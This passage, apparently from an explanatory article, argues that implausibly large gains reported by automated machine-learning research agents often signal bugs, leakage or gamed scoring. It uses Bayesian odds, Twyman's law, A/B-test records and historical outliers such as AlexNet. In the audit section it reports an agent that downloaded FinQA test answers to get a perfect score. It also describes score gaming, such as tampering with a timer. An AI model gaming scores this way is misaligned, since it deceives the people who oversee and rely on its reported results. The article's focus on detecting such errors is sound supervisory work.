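# Implausibly large improvements as evidence of error in automated machine-learning experiments

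## What it means to distrust a result for being too good

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and scores experiments with little or no human help. In machine learning, where programs learn a task from data, such an agent can run a hundred experiments in a night and report the one with the best score. Occasionally that score is far better than any before it. The improvement may be real, but a mistake in the experiment can produce the same score, and some mistakes produce very large apparent improvements. Many people who run experiments professionally therefore treat a very large improvement as a reason to check the result.

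### A perfect score in a chatbot contest

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026), a Meta paper about a research agent of the same name, describes a clear case. An agent was working on a contest from MLE-bench, a benchmark that enters AI agents in past Kaggle data-science competitions. People had compared answers from two chatbots, and the agent had to build a model that predicted the probabilities that chatbot A won, chatbot B won, or the two tied. The agent reported a log-loss of 0.0, which is a perfect score.

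Log-loss is the average of −ln p over all comparisons, where p is the probability the model assigned to the true outcome. Lower is better. A model that gave the true outcome a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.11 on that comparison. At 0.5 it scores 0.69, and at 0.01 it scores 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. A model that always assigns each of the three outcomes a probability of one third scores ln 3, about 1.10, on every comparison.

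To reach a log-loss of exactly zero, a model must give the true outcome a probability of 1 in every comparison. Even an ideal model could not do this here, because the outcomes record people's tastes. Two people can read the same pair of answers and vote differently, and no prediction from the text can give both votes a probability of 1.

The cause was a mismatch between text labels and numeric ones. The contest data marks the outcome in three columns, named winner_model_a, winner_model_b and winner_tie. The agent's code turned these into a single label for each comparison. A comment in the code shows that the agent expected the labels 0, 1 and 2, but the code produced the column names as text. The agent then called the log-loss function of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and listed the possible labels as the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned 0.0 without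 raising an error.

The scoring function would have returned 0.0 for any prediction. Hambardzumyan and colleagues demonstrated this by making the same arbitrary prediction for three comparisons, with probabilities of 0.3 for model A, 0.3 for model B and 0.4 for a tie. The true outcomes were B, A and B, so the correct log-loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20, which is worse than an even guess would score. The function still returned 0.0. The agent's perfect score therefore gave no information about the quality of its model, and the paper calls that model unremarkable.

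A person who saw that score would probably look for a bug, but an automated search does so only if someone has built in that check. The usual search compares each new candidate with the best one so far and keeps whichever scored better. Log-loss cannot go below zero, so no later candidate could beat this one. If the search relies on scores that the agents compute themselves, the faulty candidate stays at the top permanently, and any new candidate that reuses its code may have the same bug.

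### Data sets, metric, baseline and harness

Machine-learning researchers divide their data into three sets so that they do not test a model on examples it was trained on. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose among them, and leave the test set alone until the end, when they use it to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new data. Held-out data is data that nobody has used for training or for choosing among versions, so a validation set no longer counts as held-out once choices depend on it.

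The agent in the chatbot contest used cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and uses each in turn as the validation set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the split in advance for their own system. The agents trained on 80% of the labelled data. Another 10% was used to score candidates during the search, and the last 10% was used only to pick the winner after the search ended. The agents never saw the labels of either 10% portion, and the final result was measured on a separate test set. Two validation portions were needed because a long search gradually adapts to the data used to guide it, which makes that data less reliable for picking the winner.

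A metric, such as log-loss, is a rule that turns a model's output into a score. The baseline is the score of the method that a new result is compared with, and the gain is the difference between the new score and the baseline on a stated metric. Where lower is better, as with log-loss, the gain is a reduction. Suppose the baseline in the chatbot contest had been 1.05. A new model with a valid score of 1.03 would have a gain of 0.02, while the false score of 0.0 would have a gain of 1.05, more than fifty times as large.

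The harness is the code that runs an experiment, computes its score and records it. In the chatbot contest, the agent had written the scoring part of the harness, so its mistake in handling labels made the measurement faulty.

### The loop of an automated experimenter

Most research agents repeatedly propose a change, run the experiment, score the result, and keep the change only if the score improved. A simple and much-copied example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It gives an agent a working script that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor. The agent may change anything in this script, from the model's design to its learning settings. It must not change a second file, which prepares the data and contains the evaluation code. A human writes the agent's instructions in plain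 language in a third file.

Each training run lasts five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 a night. The metric is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, and lower is better. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which adapts Karpathy's program, calculates it as the sum of −ln p over all tokens (short pieces of text), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, divided by the text's length in bytes and by ln 2. Bits per byte is the log-loss of the chatbot contest in different units.

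The loop does find real improvements. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or one in 35. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The search had not used the larger model, so the speedup is independent evidence that the changes help.

Preventing the agent from editing the evaluation code removes one source of error. The agent's instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses the same task, prohibit changes to the evaluation function, the time limit, the amount of evaluation text and the data files. A run that crashes or prints no readable score normally counts as a failure. Some risk of error remains. The agent edits the training script, which prints the score used to judge each run. The loop also uses only a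 validation score, so all hundred experiments in a night are scored on the same text.

Errors can also come from outside the loop. An engineer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly left autoresearch running overnight on a rented machine. The agent ran 40 experiments, of which it kept nine, discarded 28 and lost three to crashes, and the validation loss fell by 5.9%. But a linter, a program that tidies code automatically, changed one of the learning settings from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the training script. The agent checked the saved history of its changes but never the file that ran. The engineer lost about four hours of computing and found the fault only by reading the logs after progress had stalled. Suspicion of large gains would not have caught it, because all the scores looked plausible.

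### Twyman's law

Statisticians were wary of striking numbers long before AI agents ran experiments. Twyman's law states that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". It is named after Tony Twyman, who measured television and radio audiences in Britain for more than fifty years, according to Daily Research News Online's *Obituary* (2014). Twyman apparently never put the law in writing, and *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020), a chapter in a textbook on online experiments, notes that several versions exist. The reasoning behind all of them is that errors big enough to produce a startling figure are more common than real changes that large.

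The law is now a working rule among people who run A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and compares the results. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applies it to a test that a trade website had published as a success story. On the old page, 3 of 82 visitors did what the company wanted, such as buying something or signing up. On the new page, 12 of 75 did, a 337% increase in the rate. The result passed the usual check for statistical significance, but Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer had been involved in tens of thousands of such tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen a change raise that rate by nearly that much. They concluded that nobody should trust the result. The website later added that the test had been too small and suggested rerunning it.

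That test may have run correctly. It had only 15 successes in total, so a few visitors acting differently would have changed the result substantially. The law doesn't specify why a strange figure is wrong, and "usually" allows for the figure to be right. Applying the law also requires knowing what an ordinary figure looks like. Kohavi and colleagues could call 337% implausible because they had a long record of past results to compare it with. A research agent that starts each task afresh has no such record unless someone supplies it.

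### Five explanations of a large gain

When a research agent reports a large gain, there are five main possibilities.

- A real advance. The new method does the task better, and the gain holds up on data that had no part in finding it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent built a text-alignment program for recordings of Quran recitation. It beat a system that engineers had refined by hand over months by a factor of about ten on held-out data, and has since replaced that system in the live application.
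- Leakage. Information reaches training or model selection that would not be available when the model is really used. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes an agent that had to predict people's learning styles from accounts of their study habits. Its draft script trained and validated the model on the same half of the data, so the model could have scored well from memory. The agent caught this while rereading the draft, before the script had produced any score at all.
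- Contamination. This is leakage through pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text: the model has already seen the test questions, their answers or close copies. On a benchmark of programming problems called APPS, the agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built chose a ready-made coding model whose training data had probably included those problems or similar ones.
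- Faulty or gamed scoring. The number does not measure how well the model does the task. The log-loss of 0.0 came from an accidental fault. Gaming means raising the measured score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task, as an agent would if it was asked for faster code and tampered with the timer.
- Luck magnified by selection. Scores vary by chance, and picking the best of many picks out the lucky ones. If 100 changes have no effect and their scores differ only by random noise, the best of them will on average still look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the typical one. In a Hacker News thread that the user simonpure started about autoresearch, a commenter pointed out that the last improvement on Karpathy's chart was a switch of random seed from 42 to 137. The seed only fixes the random choices made during training, so the "improvement" was a different roll of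 the dice.

A supervisor cannot tell from the size of a gain which of these produced it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result they had on record in 11 of them. They then read the code of every solution. Six of the 11 were clean and five raised concerns. One clean result cut the error in predicting a property of molecules by 29%. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the test answers and looked them up. It scored 1.0 against a published best of 0.78, an improvement of 28%. The two percentages come from different metrics, so they are not strictly comparable, but a supervisor who saw only those figures would have had no grounds for trusting one result more than the other. The perfect score on FinQA was a better warning sign than the size of the improvement.

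## Why a larger gain can be weaker evidence of progress

Size could not separate the false FinQA result from the clean molecule result. Over many results it can still be informative, because false gains may be more common among the large ones. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Real gains of a given kind are mostly small.
2. Errors affect too many results to ignore.
3. Errors produce very large gains more often than real advances do.
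4. Therefore, above some size, an error is the likelier explanation of a gain.

"Error" here means leakage, contamination, or faulty or gamed scoring. Luck has to be treated separately because a statistical test can show that luck is an unlikely explanation for a gain, but it can't show that a bug is unlikely.

### Evidence for the premises

Companies that run A/B tests have some of the longest records of gains. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, put typical gains below 1% and describe gains above 2% or 3% as rare. They examined a published claim that rounding the corners of web page elements had raised the click-through rate by 55%, in a test with 919 visits. Before new results were in, they asked practitioners to predict the effect. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten A/B tests, the median prediction was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%. In three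 new experiments, each with roughly two to three million users, the gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

Machine-learning gains can be just as small. The 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found made training 11% faster in total, or about half a percent each. But what counts as small depends on the field. In an online comment on the paper he and his colleagues wrote about misread A/B tests, Kohavi pointed out that vaccine trials look for effects of 50% or more.

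Errors are common enough to matter. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), which draws on thousands of experiments at Microsoft, suggests that the most common reason for misreading a change in a metric is a bug that engineers introduced while building the new feature. It gives no rate, but a study of Microsoft's search engine Bing allows a rough estimate. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) discarded every test with visible warning signs, such as groups of unexpected size, which left 1,505. They then removed tests with engineering and design problems, which left 1,466. At least 2.6% of the 1,505 tests therefore had a problem that the first screening missed.

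The error rate for research agents could be much higher. Nearly half of the record-beating solutions that Hambardzumyan and colleagues read raised concerns, but those results were unusually good, so that share isn't an error rate for all of an agent's experiments.

Some errors produce gains that real improvements almost never reach. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Bing show users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because they clicked on more advertisements. In slides for a 2022 talk, Kohavi and colleagues estimated that perhaps 1 in 10,000 Bing experiments really improves a key metric by 10%.

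Errors are likely to be over-represented among the largest gains because a real improvement has to overcome part of what makes a task difficult, while a bug can bypass the difficulty completely, as the label mismatch in the chatbot contest did. This can be true even though many errors have small effects, like the altered learning setting in the overnight autoresearch run.

### The odds of error

Bayes' rule turns the premises into a formula. Let e be the error rate, meaning the share of all results that are faulty, and let g be the observed gain. Write f_error(g) for the probability density of a gain of size g among faulty results, and f_real(g) for the density among valid ones. Then:

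odds of error = [e / (1 − e)] × [f_error(g) / f_real(g)]

The first bracket gives the odds of error before anyone has seen the gain, and the second gives the change in those odds once the size of the gain is known. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of error. f_real depends mainly on the effect-size prior, the distribution of true gains expected before seeing a result, based on past experiments of the same kind. Measurement noise makes f_real somewhat wider than the prior.

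The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of results are faulty, so the starting odds of error are 1 to 49. Real gains in accuracy are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Gains from errors are also normally distributed with a mean of zero, but their standard deviation is 10 points.

For an observed gain of 2 points, the probability density is about 0.039 among faulty results and 0.00027 among valid ones. A faulty result is therefore about 146 times as likely as a valid one to show this gain. Multiplying 146 by the prior odds of error, 1/49, gives odds of about 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of error.

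The normal distribution makes extreme values very rare, but large real gains may not be that rare. A Student t distribution is also bell-shaped, but its fatter tails make extreme values much more common. The last column of the table uses a Student t distribution for the real gains, with 3 degrees of freedom (fewer means fatter tails) and a scale of 0.5 points. Everything else stays the same.

| Observed gain (points) | Probability of error, real gains normal | Probability of error, real gains Student t |
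|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 4% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 4% |

If real gains are normally distributed, error becomes the more likely explanation once a gain exceeds about 1.9 points. The exact error rate matters little in this case, since raising it from 0.2% to 10% only lowers the threshold from 2.1 points to 1.6. If real gains are fat-tailed, the threshold is about 4.8 points, and the same change in the error rate lowers it from 9.4 points to 3.0. A supervisor who expects occasional large advances therefore needs a much better estimate of how often the experiments go wrong.

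### Which distribution has the heavier tail

In the bottom row of the table, where real gains are fat-tailed, the probability of error rises to 98% at 20 points and then falls to 4% at 50. It falls because the normal distribution assumed for errors makes a 50-point error almost impossible. The Student t distribution used for real gains falls off much more slowly, so beyond about 42 points a real gain is again the more likely explanation.

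The row shows how much the result depends on the third premise. The calculation doesn't justify trusting a 50-point gain, since a scoring bug can easily produce one. If errors and real advances had the same distribution of gains, the ratio in the formula would be 1 at every size and the probability of error would stay at 2%. If real gains have the heavier tail, the conclusion reverses and a larger gain is more likely to be real.

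Statisticians have long studied this kind of conflict between an observation and prior expectations. According to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), Bruno de Finetti described in 1961 how an observation could lose influence as it moved further from the rest. *Bayesian robustness modelling of scale and location parameters using regularly varying distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) summarises later work by Philip Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan, which gave conditions under which the analysis rejects either the conflicting data or the prior. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) explains that models built entirely from normal distributions instead produce a compromise between the two.

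Applying the analysis to an agent's results means discounting an extreme score if errors are heavy-tailed, but accepting it and abandoning the expectation of a small gain if real gains are heavy-tailed instead.

### The difference from ordinary shrinkage

Many companies adjust large results downwards using a method called shrinkage, which pulls each observed gain towards the average of past gains. This corrects for luck, which tends to inflate the results that get selected. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) presents a version that corrects the bias from using the same data both to pick the winners and to estimate their effects.

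Burson and Kessler (2026), in *Robust Estimation of Prior Parameters in Normal-Normal Empirical Bayes*, give the standard formula for normal distributions. If true gains have mean μ and variance σ², and the measurement noise has variance τ², then:

estimated true gain = [σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × g + [τ² / (σ² + τ²)] × μ

Suppose μ is zero and true gains and noise have the same variance. The formula then halves every observed gain, so 1 point becomes 0.5 and 10 points become 5. A larger observed gain still gives a larger estimate.

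That stops being true once some results may be faulty. A mixture model treats each result as coming from either a valid experiment or a faulty one. If a faulty score carries no information about the new method, the best estimate of that method's true gain is the average for all methods, which is zero in the illustrative example. Ignoring measurement noise, the overall estimate is then the observed gain multiplied by the probability that the result is valid.

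If real gains are normally distributed, an observed gain of 1 point gives an estimated real gain of 0.99. The estimate peaks at about 1.4 points, for an observed gain of about 1.5. It falls to 0.5 for an observed gain of 2 points and to almost zero for a gain of 3. Someone choosing between two unchecked methods should therefore prefer one with a 1-point gain to one with a 3-point gain. If real gains are fat-tailed, the estimate still declines, but later. It peaks at about 2.7 points and is down to 0.8 for an observed gain of 10.

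*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same rise and fall in an example about repeated evidence. Archaeologists test a Roman pot for a trace element to learn whether it came from Britain or Italy. The test is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of all pots come from workshops that added the element during production, and these test positive 90% of the time, whichever country they came from.

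If every test on a pot is positive, the probability that it is British peaks at about 95% after five tests, then falls to about 62% by twenty tests and keeps falling towards 50%. An ordinary British pot would probably have produced some negative results by then, so a long unbroken run of positives suggests a pot from one of the unusual workshops, for which the test is useless.

### Statistical significance and false-positive risk

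A bug can produce a statistically significant result, although people often cite significance to answer doubts about a result. Significance depends on the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the change had no effect and the analysis's other assumptions were true. Those assumptions include correct data and code. A bug that creates the same false gain in every run can therefore lead to a low p-value, because chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent gain.

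Nearly all the misleading figures that Dmitriev and colleagues collected were statistically significant. In one test, links on Microsoft's MSN home page opened in a new browser tab instead of the same one. The home page seemed to take 8.32% longer to load, although the engineers had changed only one line of code. People had been returning to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. Once the page stayed open in its own tab, those fast reloads disappeared from the average. More visitors would have made this false slowdown even more statistically significant.

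Chance can also mislead more often than people expect. Kohavi and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive risk, which is the probability that a statistically significant result reflects no real effect:

false-positive risk = απ / [απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of tested ideas that have no real effect, α is the probability that such an idea passes the significance test by chance, and 1 − β is the test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect. Kohavi and colleagues set power at 80% and α at 0.025, because they use the usual two-sided 5% threshold but count only improvements. The risk is then 26.4% for Airbnb's search team, where about 8% of ideas succeed, and 5.9% for Microsoft, where 33% succeed. If power falls to 20%, the Airbnb team's risk rises to 59%.

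The 337% increase published by the trade website looks weak by this measure. The test had only about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. Even assuming Microsoft's success rate, the false-positive risk would have been 63%. Lowering that risk to 5% would have required a p-value below 0.0016, but the website reported 0.009.

False-positive risk, like the odds-of-error formula, combines a starting probability with the relative likelihood of the evidence. But it covers only chance, and it depends on whether a result passed the threshold, not on how large the gain was. When chance is the only rival explanation, a larger gain measured with the same precision is stronger evidence of some real effect. Kohavi said in a comment on the paper that a larger increase from the same small test would justify believing in an improvement, though the measured size would probably be hugely inflated.

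### Nine out of ten extreme results

In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* (2023), Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation platform and also worked at Airbnb, recalls invoking Twyman's law many times when colleagues at both companies presented extreme results. "Probably 9 out of 10 times", they found a problem that invalidated the result.

If 2% of all experiments had been faulty, as in the illustrative example, and 90% of the extreme results were flawed, then extreme results would be 441 times as common among faulty experiments as among valid ones. With an error rate of 20%, they would be 36 times as common. Either ratio would strongly support the third premise.

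The 90% figure, however, comes from an expert's memory. Kohavi doesn't count the cases or define an extreme result, and may have challenged results that also looked suspicious for other reasons. There is also no comparison group, and engineers might have found flaws in many ordinary results if they had searched those equally hard. The figure is based on A/B tests at two large companies, where years of improvement had already used up many of the easy gains. It supports checking extreme results, but a machine-learning team shouldn't use 90% as its own probability of error.

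Kohavi and colleagues retell a case from a statistics textbook in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tested rounded corners on its donation box and measured an effect of −15%. Staff thought this implausibly large and contacted an outside statistician, who noticed that the two groups were unbalanced. A bug had made the share of data in the group with rounded corners vary between 50% and 100% during the test, when it should have stayed at 50%. Because the measured effect was a loss, a team looking only for suspicious gains would have missed the bug.

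### The case for expecting large gains

The Bing data that supplied the rough error rate are also the strongest evidence against treating large gains as implausible. Azevedo and colleagues measured how each test changed the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The standard deviation of these changes was 0.063%, but the largest was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations from the average. A normal distribution would essentially never produce such a value. The Student t distribution they fitted to the true effects had between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, so its tails were even fatter than those in the table's last column.

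Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, calculated how much to shrink results when the distribution of effects has fat tails. They found that small gains should be shrunk heavily, because most of them are luck, and the largest hardly at all. They also cite evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) reaches a similar result for 61 A/B tests, where two methods left the four largest effects almost unchanged.

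Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) ask in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, the published version of the Bing study, whether most of the total benefit comes from typical ideas or from rare large successes. If it comes from rare successes, a company that dismisses its largest results may lose most of the value of its experiments. The same would apply to a research agent. A rule that rejected every large gain would have discarded the Quran-alignment program.

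But fat tails in a record of past results may come from errors. Azevedo and colleagues warned in 2018 that a few large flukes could make normally distributed effects look fat-tailed, so they removed suspect tests before measuring the tails. Their estimate therefore describes results that had passed checks. A new result from an agent has not passed any, so it deserves less trust than a Bing result of the same relative size.

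Burson and Kessler simulated 1,000 tests and replaced five of the results with extreme values, which raised the estimated variance of true effects more than tenfold. In real data from Amazon, the estimated standard deviation for one metric differed by a factor of more than 50 between half-year periods. Limiting the influence of extreme results reduced the difference to a factor of less than two. They add that extreme results can be real effects or data faults, and that companies often lack the resources and knowledge to tell which.

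The Bing study is still good evidence that a normal distribution is the wrong model for real gains, at least in that setting. With the illustrative numbers, switching to a fat-tailed distribution lowers the probability that a 3-point gain is false from near certainty to 15%, but a 10-point gain remains 92% likely to be false.

### Whether the argument assumes its own conclusion

An agent that expects only small gains and rejects every large one as an error could never learn that its expectation was wrong. The classic target of this objection is the philosopher David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles, in which he argued that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Critics replied that Hume had ruled out miracles in advance by treating all past experience as evidence against them.

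Richard Price, an eighteenth-century critic of Hume, pointed out that people rightly believe newspaper reports of lottery results, although the odds against any particular number are enormous. A misprint could just as easily produce any of the other numbers, so in the formula f_error is as tiny as f_real for the number that appeared. A perfect benchmark score is different, because several common bugs produce exactly that score. An improbable result is therefore suspicious only if some error would produce it more readily.

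The argument concerns what to believe from the size of a gain before anyone has checked it, so a very large gain can still turn out to be real. In the illustrative example, a 2-point gain has a one-in-four chance of being real, and passing a good independent check would raise that chance. Kohavi writes that the most extreme results in his own teaching examples replicated several times.

This reply fails if the prior is too confident. If real gains are assumed to follow a normal distribution, the odds that a 4-point gain comes from an error are about 74 billion to one, and no realistic check could overcome them. Nobody has run enough experiments to justify such odds, which come from extending the normal curve far beyond the data. A supervisor who relied on them really would be assuming the conclusion. A fat-tailed prior avoids this problem.

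The record of past gains can become circular in a similar way. If an agent deletes large gains without checking them, only small ones will remain in its record, and later large gains will look even less plausible. Burson and Kessler keep every result when they estimate the prior, and give less weight only to results more than 15 standard deviations from the model's prediction. A result 30 standard deviations away counts a quarter as much as an ordinary one. This affected fewer than 0.1% of tests at Amazon.

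## How large a real improvement can be

To judge whether a gain is suspicious, a supervisor needs to know how often real gains reach that size. For an actual task, this effect-size prior has to come from past experiments, and it can only show that a gain is improbable. Label noise, randomness in the data and hardware speed can each set a ceiling that no valid result can pass. An improbable gain may prove real when checked, but if a gain passes a ceiling, either the result or the ceiling is wrong.

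### Building an effect-size prior

The best starting point is a record of every past attempt on the same task and metric, including the failures. It shows what share of changes help and how large the gain usually is when one does. A record from a different metric can mislead. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Much of the difference in capability came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Anyone who expected the capability score to follow the loss would have suspected an error, even though the gain was real.

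To measure how much scores vary when the method stays the same, the experimenter next trains the baseline several times with different random seeds and calculates the standard deviation of the scores, s. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If s is 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, this is about 0.28 points, so a gain of 0.3 points from one run of each method is weak evidence of an improvement. Averaging five runs of each method lowers the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.13 points. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran several seeds because they were comparing models on benchmark questions, which gave noisier results than pretraining loss.

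Seed noise matters most for small gains. A large gain should also be compared with the room left for improvement. Five extra points of accuracy remove a tenth of the errors of a model that starts at 50%, but half the errors of one that starts at 90%. The following ratio puts both on one scale:

share of error removed = (E₀ − E₁) / (E₀ − E_min)

Here E₀ is the baseline's error, E₁ is the new method's error, and E_min is the lowest error any method could reach. People often set E_min to zero because they don't know its value, which understates the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If the baseline's error is 10% and 4% is unavoidable, a method that reaches 7% has removed half of the avoidable error.

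The clean gains in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' audit ranged from 6% to 29%. The largest, 29% on the molecule task, looked similar to a false 28% gain on FinQA. Measuring gains as a share of the remaining error separates the two, because the FinQA gain was 100% on that scale.

### Typical gains

The useful changes that Karpathy's agent found each sped up training by about half a percent. In the engineer's overnight run for O'Reilly, the nine changes that the agent kept lowered the validation loss by an average of about 0.7% each. The success rates, 3% for Karpathy's agent and 22% for the engineer's, aren't comparable, because the engineer's changes only had to beat the best score so far in one run, while Karpathy's also sped up a larger model. The sizes of the improvements are still a rough guide to how large a real one can be. A single experiment that appeared to lower the loss by 6% would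 match the combined effect of the engineer's nine changes.

The prior should also narrow as a search continues. The engineer's biggest gain came in the fourth experiment, when the agent halved the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment. Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping, although the linter's interference may have contributed. The engineer also describes how Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, applied the same loop to the company's template software and made rendering 53% faster through 93 changes, an average of less than 1% per change.

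Open contests provide longer series of improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarises an analysis of the contest by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over 77 records, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, an average reduction of 4% to 5% per record.

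Some steps were much larger, and not all of them needed a deep idea. METR (2026) credits shallow and moderate changes with about 21× of the total 31× speedup. One of these was record 12, which adopted FlexAttention, then newly released software, and cut the time from 7.2 minutes to about 5.0, or by 30%, according to the contest's public list. An agent that imports a tool nobody has yet tried on the task could get a similar speedup.

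The list contains only successes, so it can't show how rarely a change helps. In a later note on the cost of AI research, METR (2026) warns that reports of gains found by AI have the same bias. It adds that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems but be unable to improve code that experts have already optimised heavily. A prior based on lightly tuned problems would therefore overestimate the likely gains on a heavily tuned one.

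A reported speedup can also be compared with what people usually spend to achieve one. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% speedup in the contest. At that rate, a 20% speedup would take about 18 successive 1% speedups and cost $45,000. If an agent reports a 20% speedup after spending a few dollars on computing, its supervisor has reason to check it closely, though the same article notes that agents often solve simple, low-cost tasks faster than people do.

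Doubling the speed is ordinary for GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 59 kernel problems. Depending on the model and which of the paper's tools the agents used, their average speedups over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, included 1.27×, 1.56× and 2.07×. In the speedrun, doubling the speed would take about 15 average records.

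The prior also depends on which parts of the system the agent may change. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of model recipes and datasets dating from 2019 to 2025, and compared how much compute each combination needed to reach a given capability. Better model recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and better data reduced it by a factor of 12. An agent that can edit only the model and its training settings, as in Karpathy's program, should therefore produce smaller gains than one that can also choose the data.

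### Published gains that shrank

Past gains are easy to collect from published papers, but these papers often compare a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim re-examined four years of work on metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers in the field had often reported more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods.

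Some of those papers gave the new method a stronger underlying network than the old ones, and others used test-set scores to decide when to stop training. Musgrave and his co-authors trained the old and new methods with the same network, gave each the same automated search for good settings, and used cross-validation to choose among versions. Under those conditions, the newer methods were barely better than the old ones.

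Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom found in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018) that, after automated tuning, a standard design from the 1990s outperformed more recent ones.

A research agent can easily repeat the mistake by running a hundred experiments on its own method and none on the baseline. Part of the gain then comes from the extra tuning, so the gain is weak evidence for the new idea even if the code is correct and the score accurate. A prior for the size of real gains should be based on comparisons with equal tuning where these exist, and otherwise set lower than the published gains.

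### AlexNet and AlphaFold 2

Some gains far larger than earlier ones have been real. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network now known as AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest. Each entry had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. The best AlexNet entry was wrong on 15.3% of the test images and the runner-up on 26.2%, so AlexNet's error rate was 42% lower.

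Contestants did not have the test labels. They sent their predictions to the organisers, who calculated the scores. AlexNet's best entry did use extra training images from the wider ImageNet collection, but without them its error was still only 16.4%. The organisers' history of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015), gives the winning error rates without extra data:

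| Year | Winner's error | Share of the previous winner's error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |

Before 2012, the ImageNet competition had seen only one improvement, of 9%. AlexNet's improvement that year was four times as large. Under a strict prior, this result would have looked like a probable error. Most entrants then switched to similar networks, and within two years gains of that size were normal.

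AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, was an even larger outlier. It entered CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next-best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The official ranking adds up how far each team scored above the average on each protein, and AlphaFold 2 received 244 points to the runner-up's 91.

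The contest's design made leakage difficult. The organisers chose proteins whose structures laboratories had determined but not published, or were about to determine, and collected the predictions before releasing the answers. According to Robert Service's report in *Science* in November 2020, the organisers still worried that DeepMind might have cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore added a microbial protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for ten years.

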